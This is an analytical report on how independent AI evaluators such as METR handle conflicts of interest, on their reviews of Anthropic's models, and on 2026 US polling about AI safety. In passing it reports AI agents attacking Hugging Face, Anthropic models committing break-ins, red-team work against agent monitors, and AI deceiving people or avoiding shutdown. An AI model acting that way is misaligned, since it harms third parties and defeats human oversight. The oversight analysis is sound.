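- METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the evaluator in talks about a job was not yet an employee.
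- A report on AI and mental health by the evaluator Transluce, which covered GPT‑4o. One of its authors had earlier advised OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI.
- METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. One contributor had recently left OpenAI, which METR's AEF-1 checklist did not mention.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures. METR told readers about the conflict although the checklist did not ask, so its honesty isn't in doubt here. But readers still have to guess how much the prospect of a job affected the evaluator's judgement. Taking that person off the project would have removed the problem. METR may have had few people who could replace them, but that is no reason to leave a rule requiring this out of a standard.

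AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar that company's competitors from doing so. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not prevent the arrangement. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

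Goodfire's case shows why it is hard to say how such a tie would bias an evaluator. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, owns a small share of Goodfire, which might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI. That could please people who worry about leniency, but it would still make Goodfire's findings unreliable. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a small shareholder usually can't control a company.

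He adds that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, that it does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He illustrates several of these gaps with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, accepts money from their father's charity to assess that company, and then takes a job there. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

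AEF-1 has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator in that position would have to obey. Specific questions still help, because people are bad at recognising their own conflicts and a false answer to a clear question is easier to prove. The forum could close most of the gaps by copying rules used elsewhere and asking about the past four years, pending job offers, siblings and close friends, and donors' shareholdings. Evaluators' hope of being invited back is harder to deal with, because someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator.

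### Has METR been soft on the companies?

Ties give METR a possible reason to be lenient. Whether it has been is a separate matter, and its published work gives some evidence.

In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also published its original review next to a later version that reflected Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

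This is fairly good evidence against the claim that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. Bass's theory about hype does not explain the review well either, since criticizing a survey does not advertise a model's power. But the review did Anthropic little harm, because the model was already on sale and METR agreed that it was safe in the respect that mattered. An evaluator that wanted to look independent without harming Anthropic might write something similar.

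In March a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Another did the same at OpenAI in the autumn with a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. Companies invite such tests to fix the weaknesses they reveal, so these results are better evidence of METR's skill than of its willingness to criticise the companies. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was much more embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that METR would be as frank about Anthropic. Comparing that account with METR's findings on the four break-ins by Anthropic's own models would be a better test.

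METR's most important report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November, as the company was preparing to sell shares. METR had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it was very unsure of that number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR, again without much confidence, saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year.

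In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. thezvi also notes that METR's team had not expected so much acceleration, so they were not just confirming what they already believed.

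However, investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. Both Anthropic's critics and its shareholders could therefore welcome the report's result, so it can't settle whether METR is independent. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. This was the most flattering evidence, but METR treated it as very weak. An evaluator trying to raise the share price could have given it much more weight.

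The redactions are a bigger problem. The terms of this investigation, which was separate from the embedded scheme, allowed Anthropic to remove non-public information. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions and that he shared many of them.

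McCandlish may be right that publishing a recipe for faster progress is dangerous. But if the details stay secret, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should need to, as METR acknowledges. METR's ties to Anthropic would matter much less if outsiders could repeat the analysis. Anthropic could keep the details secret and still let a second group, with no donors or friends in common with the company, study the unredacted evidence and publish a short statement on whether it supports METR's conclusions.

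## What the public thinks of AI safety and whom it trusts

Readers of METR's redacted November report had to rely on METR's judgement. It is hard to tell how much the public trusts evaluators like METR, because pollsters usually ask about the pace of AI, new laws, companies and politicians. Those polls fairly consistently find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under binding rules, and that most distrust both the companies that build it and the government that would enforce the rules.

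### What Americans have told pollsters

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly recruited panel. Among them, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A week earlier, 73% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

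Many people say they would accept slower AI progress in return for safety. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports similar views, but most of its respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

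News organisations and universities, which have no obvious stake in AI law, ran most of these polls. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) are especially useful because both organisations repeated their questions about trust from earlier years.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
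|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or none |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | US adults | Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Bentley University and Gallup | 2026 | US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% had some or a lot |
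| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Most wanted to slow it; very few wanted to stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or none |
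| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

All of these people live in the United States, so the results don't establish what people elsewhere think. People in other countries have their own reasons for distrust. After the June directive against foreign users, for example, a researcher in Lisbon or Karachi might support strict testing but strongly object to the US government deciding who gets the model afterwards.

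### Whom people trust on safety

In autumn 2025 a polling firm working for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked 2,000 American adults directly whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the most trusted sources included AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, and that one in five people trusted nobody.

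The institute is a non-profit, so it benefits if people trust non-profits and worry about AI. The survey also gave respondents long descriptions of future AI systems. One said that many researchers believe AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. If respondents read this before the question about trust, it may have affected their answers.

In the same survey, however, 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody for guidance on safety, compared with 20% of all adults. Concern about AI evidently doesn't always lead people to trust those who warn about it. People who knew least about what AI can do viewed the industry more favourably, trusting company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and non-profits.

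An earlier Gallup survey asked who should test AI systems before release and let people choose more than one answer. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, focuses on American competitiveness and had no obvious reason to want a result that favoured outside testing, which makes the finding more convincing.

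The word "independent" probably explains much of the support for independent tests in Gallup's poll, though. Gallup did not ask about evaluators' donors or business ties, so a respondent could want independent tests and still reject both METR and Accenture as evaluators.

RAND asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose a listed arrangement picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and companies. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

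People may have chosen "none of the above" because they had no opinion yet, as Sargent and colleagues suggest, or because they distrusted everyone on the list. The survey can't separate the two groups. In its statistical analysis, each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", 12% higher odds of choosing the US government and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms.

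On 18 and 19 June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The question was probably about one of the year's biggest fights over access, in which the government had forced Fable 5 off the market six days earlier.

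Verasight also asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, a question close to the charge of regulatory capture. 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought the companies had both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. The most popular answer also stated that companies were shaping regulations to favour established firms, which may have suggested the idea to some people. Even so, many people share the critics' suspicion that AI companies are acting in their own interest.

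### Wanting rules without trusting the people who apply them

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls voters on AI to inform policymakers, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between required and voluntary government review of advanced models. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% preferred required review and 22% voluntary review. Yet four months earlier, 67% of adults had told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

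If both figures held for the same population, at least 32% of people would want the government to review models while doubting that it could regulate AI well. Those views are compatible, since someone who doubts the government's ability may still not want AI companies to review their own models.

Confidence in the government also depends on who runs it. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. A government AI institute could therefore gain or lose public trust after an election without changing how it tests models.

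Neither party is widely trusted to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The Associated Press reports that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about one safety institution by name, CAISI, the US government's AI institute. It told them that CAISI tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that a future administration could weaken or eliminate it. After hearing an argument on each side, 64% supported establishing CAISI in law, 17% opposed it and 20% were unsure.

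This is good evidence that voters like the idea of a permanent testing office, but weak evidence that they trust CAISI, because many of them may have known nothing about it except what was in the question. Some may even have supported the law because they distrusted politicians and wanted to protect the office from them. To measure trust, pollsters would have needed to ask whether people would believe CAISI if it declared a model safe, and whether they would change their minds if METR disagreed.

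None of the poll figures in the table concerns METR, AISI or restricted release. Quinnipiac came closest to the reasoning behind restricted release when it asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. It found that 52% were more worried about humans and 33% about AI agents. Restricting a model mainly defends against human misuse, so many people share the fear behind it. But they might still object to Anthropic choosing the users.

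To find out, a pollster could describe a model like Mythos and ask who should get it first: everyone, organisations chosen by the developer, or organisations chosen by an outside body. The question would have to mention that criminals might misuse the model and that a small company might go without protection. It would also need a "don't know" option, given how many people chose that answer in June.

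### How wording changes the results

Four pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was good or bad, and between 39% and 57% of respondents called it bad, depending on the poll. The last row of the table comes from a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, which The Pulse of NH described in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | What people judged | Bad | Good | Other answers |
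|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Harm and good in general | 39% | 9% | 52% said equal amounts of each |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Effect on society | 39% | 11% | About half were unsure or did not answer |
| Quinnipiac, September | Effect on their daily lives | 53% | 34% | 13% gave no opinion |
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Effect on society | 57% | 42% | Almost none |

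Ipsos ran two of these polls only weeks apart. Public opinion of AI is unlikely to have worsened so much between them, especially as the share who called AI good also rose, from 11% to 42%. The October poll left almost nobody undecided, so people with mixed feelings probably had to pick a side. Depending on the poll, a newspaper could accurately report that most Americans think AI is bad for society or that fewer than four in ten do.

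Questions about speed vary in the same way. Quinnipiac offered four options, and the Arabic-language news site El Balad gives the full results: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, 47% wanted them to slow down for the same reason, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% a faster one. That means 77% chose to stop or slow down, compared with 55% who told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good. Quinnipiac gave people a reason for slowing down, and a temporary stop to check safety is also easier to support than the complete stop that CBS News found unpopular.

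The AI Policy Institute deliberately varied the wording of eight questions about government oversight in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest when respondents chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. The standards would stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from escaping human control. Only 8% chose no regulation, which would leave users with all responsibility for illegal activity.

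The lowest figure, 59%, came from a question about government tests for national security risks. The question included critics' fears of too much government influence over private companies and slower American AI development. It also described a different proposal from the question that produced 78%, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point gap. The institute says in its report that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the 78% question contains no argument against regulation.

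A proposed temporary ban on more powerful AI gives a cleaner comparison, because the institute described the ban in nearly the same words each time. 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. A campaigner could cite the same poll to claim that most voters want a ban or that only a fifth do. The fairest reading is that voters want some rules and prefer safety standards to a ban.

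The institute called its report *The AI Safety Majority*, so it seems to have welcomed the result. It also recruited its sample from online panels that people join voluntarily, which is usually less reliable than random selection. But even on its least favourable question, 59% were in support and 23% were opposed, and Verasight found still larger majorities. In that survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The other 11% opposed it, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "not sure". That option would have lowered both figures.

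The poll results conflict more seriously on age. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. But in the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over, and concern was also higher among the young in the AP-NORC poll. Because the polls used different questions and methods, they don't clearly show that either generation is the main source of support for AI safety.

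### Before and after the summer's incidents

Much of the public's distrust came before events that might seem to explain it, such as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. Pew did its survey in February, two months before that announcement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

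Quinnipiac's polls give the most useful comparison because they asked the same question in March, before the restricted releases, and in late September, after the Hugging Face attack and the executives' calls for a slowdown. In March, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes as a sharp rise since April 2025. In September, 53% did.

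The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, after Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing AI. That was the highest share since the pollster began asking in March. But the rise could easily be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin for the difference between two polls about four.

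Opposition to data centres grew more clearly. 최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that 72% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65% in March. If the two samples were of similar size, the rise is larger than chance would normally produce. The article links the opposition to electricity prices and jobs, so people may have been reacting more to local economic concerns than to warnings about dangerous models.

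Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share among all adults fell from 31% to 27%. The share of young adults with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. These figures don't show why trust fell, because a lot else changed between the two years, including young people's expectations about work. The share who predicted that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

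A sharp rise in distrust after the attack or Amodei's essay would not prove that either caused it, because in September people were also hearing about an Anthropic researcher who had resigned in fear, an election campaign and the president's opposition to slowing AI down. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, so the warnings reached the public. But people who were already worried may have been the most likely to follow that news.

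Surveying the same people again could show who changed their minds. Annenberg repeated its main AI questions in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A randomised experiment would be better. A pollster could give half of the sample a short account of the attack before asking everyone whom they trust, then compare the two halves' answers.

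Most people may base their trust in AI on their own experience of it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 230,000 Reddit posts from late 2022 to mid-2025. Personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting generative AI, and trust slightly outweighed distrust. Reddit users are not typical of the public, and they were judging products, not institutions. People can judge a chatbot's answers for themselves, but hardly anyone can check the work of an evaluator such as METR, so its reputation depends on what others report about it.

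### Slower development and wider access

The public's wish for slower development seems to conflict with developers' complaints that safety measures make them wait. The Future of Life Institute's survey provides some evidence that the two groups do differ. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. People who work in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%, compared with 39% of all technology workers.

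The gap is narrower than it appears. Respondents could support several approaches, and heavily regulated development was also the most popular one among AI workers, so at least 4% of them must have supported both that and unrestricted development. This suggests that some had not thought the choice through or understood "unrestricted" loosely. The 52% is also uncertain because AI workers were probably a small part of the sample of 2,000 adults. The employees' letter in July showed that many developers at the leading companies want a slowdown too.

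Developers might reply that they understand the technology better than the public does. The survey's results are mixed on whether more knowledgeable people are less cautious. Of people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development. But people who did well on the survey's test of what AI can do were more cautious than those who did badly. Among the high scorers, 71% wanted developers either never to build AI that matches human experts or to confirm first that it was safe and controllable, compared with 45% of the low scorers.

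However, the test gave an advantage to people who shared the worries of the institute that commissioned the survey. To get full marks, people had to agree that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down, which are two of the institute's main worries. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes people more cautious.

The public and the developers are mostly talking about different things. Pollsters ask how fast companies should build more powerful AI, while developers such as Vonng complain that they can't use a model that already exists. A government could slow the training of new models and still require companies to sell current ones to small firms, or it could let companies train as fast as they liked and keep the results for a few large customers.

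People who want AI to slow down may therefore agree with its critics about who should control it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 63% said a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64% said the same about AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. Someone with both worries could support a slowdown and still object to Anthropic giving Mythos to JPMorganChase first.
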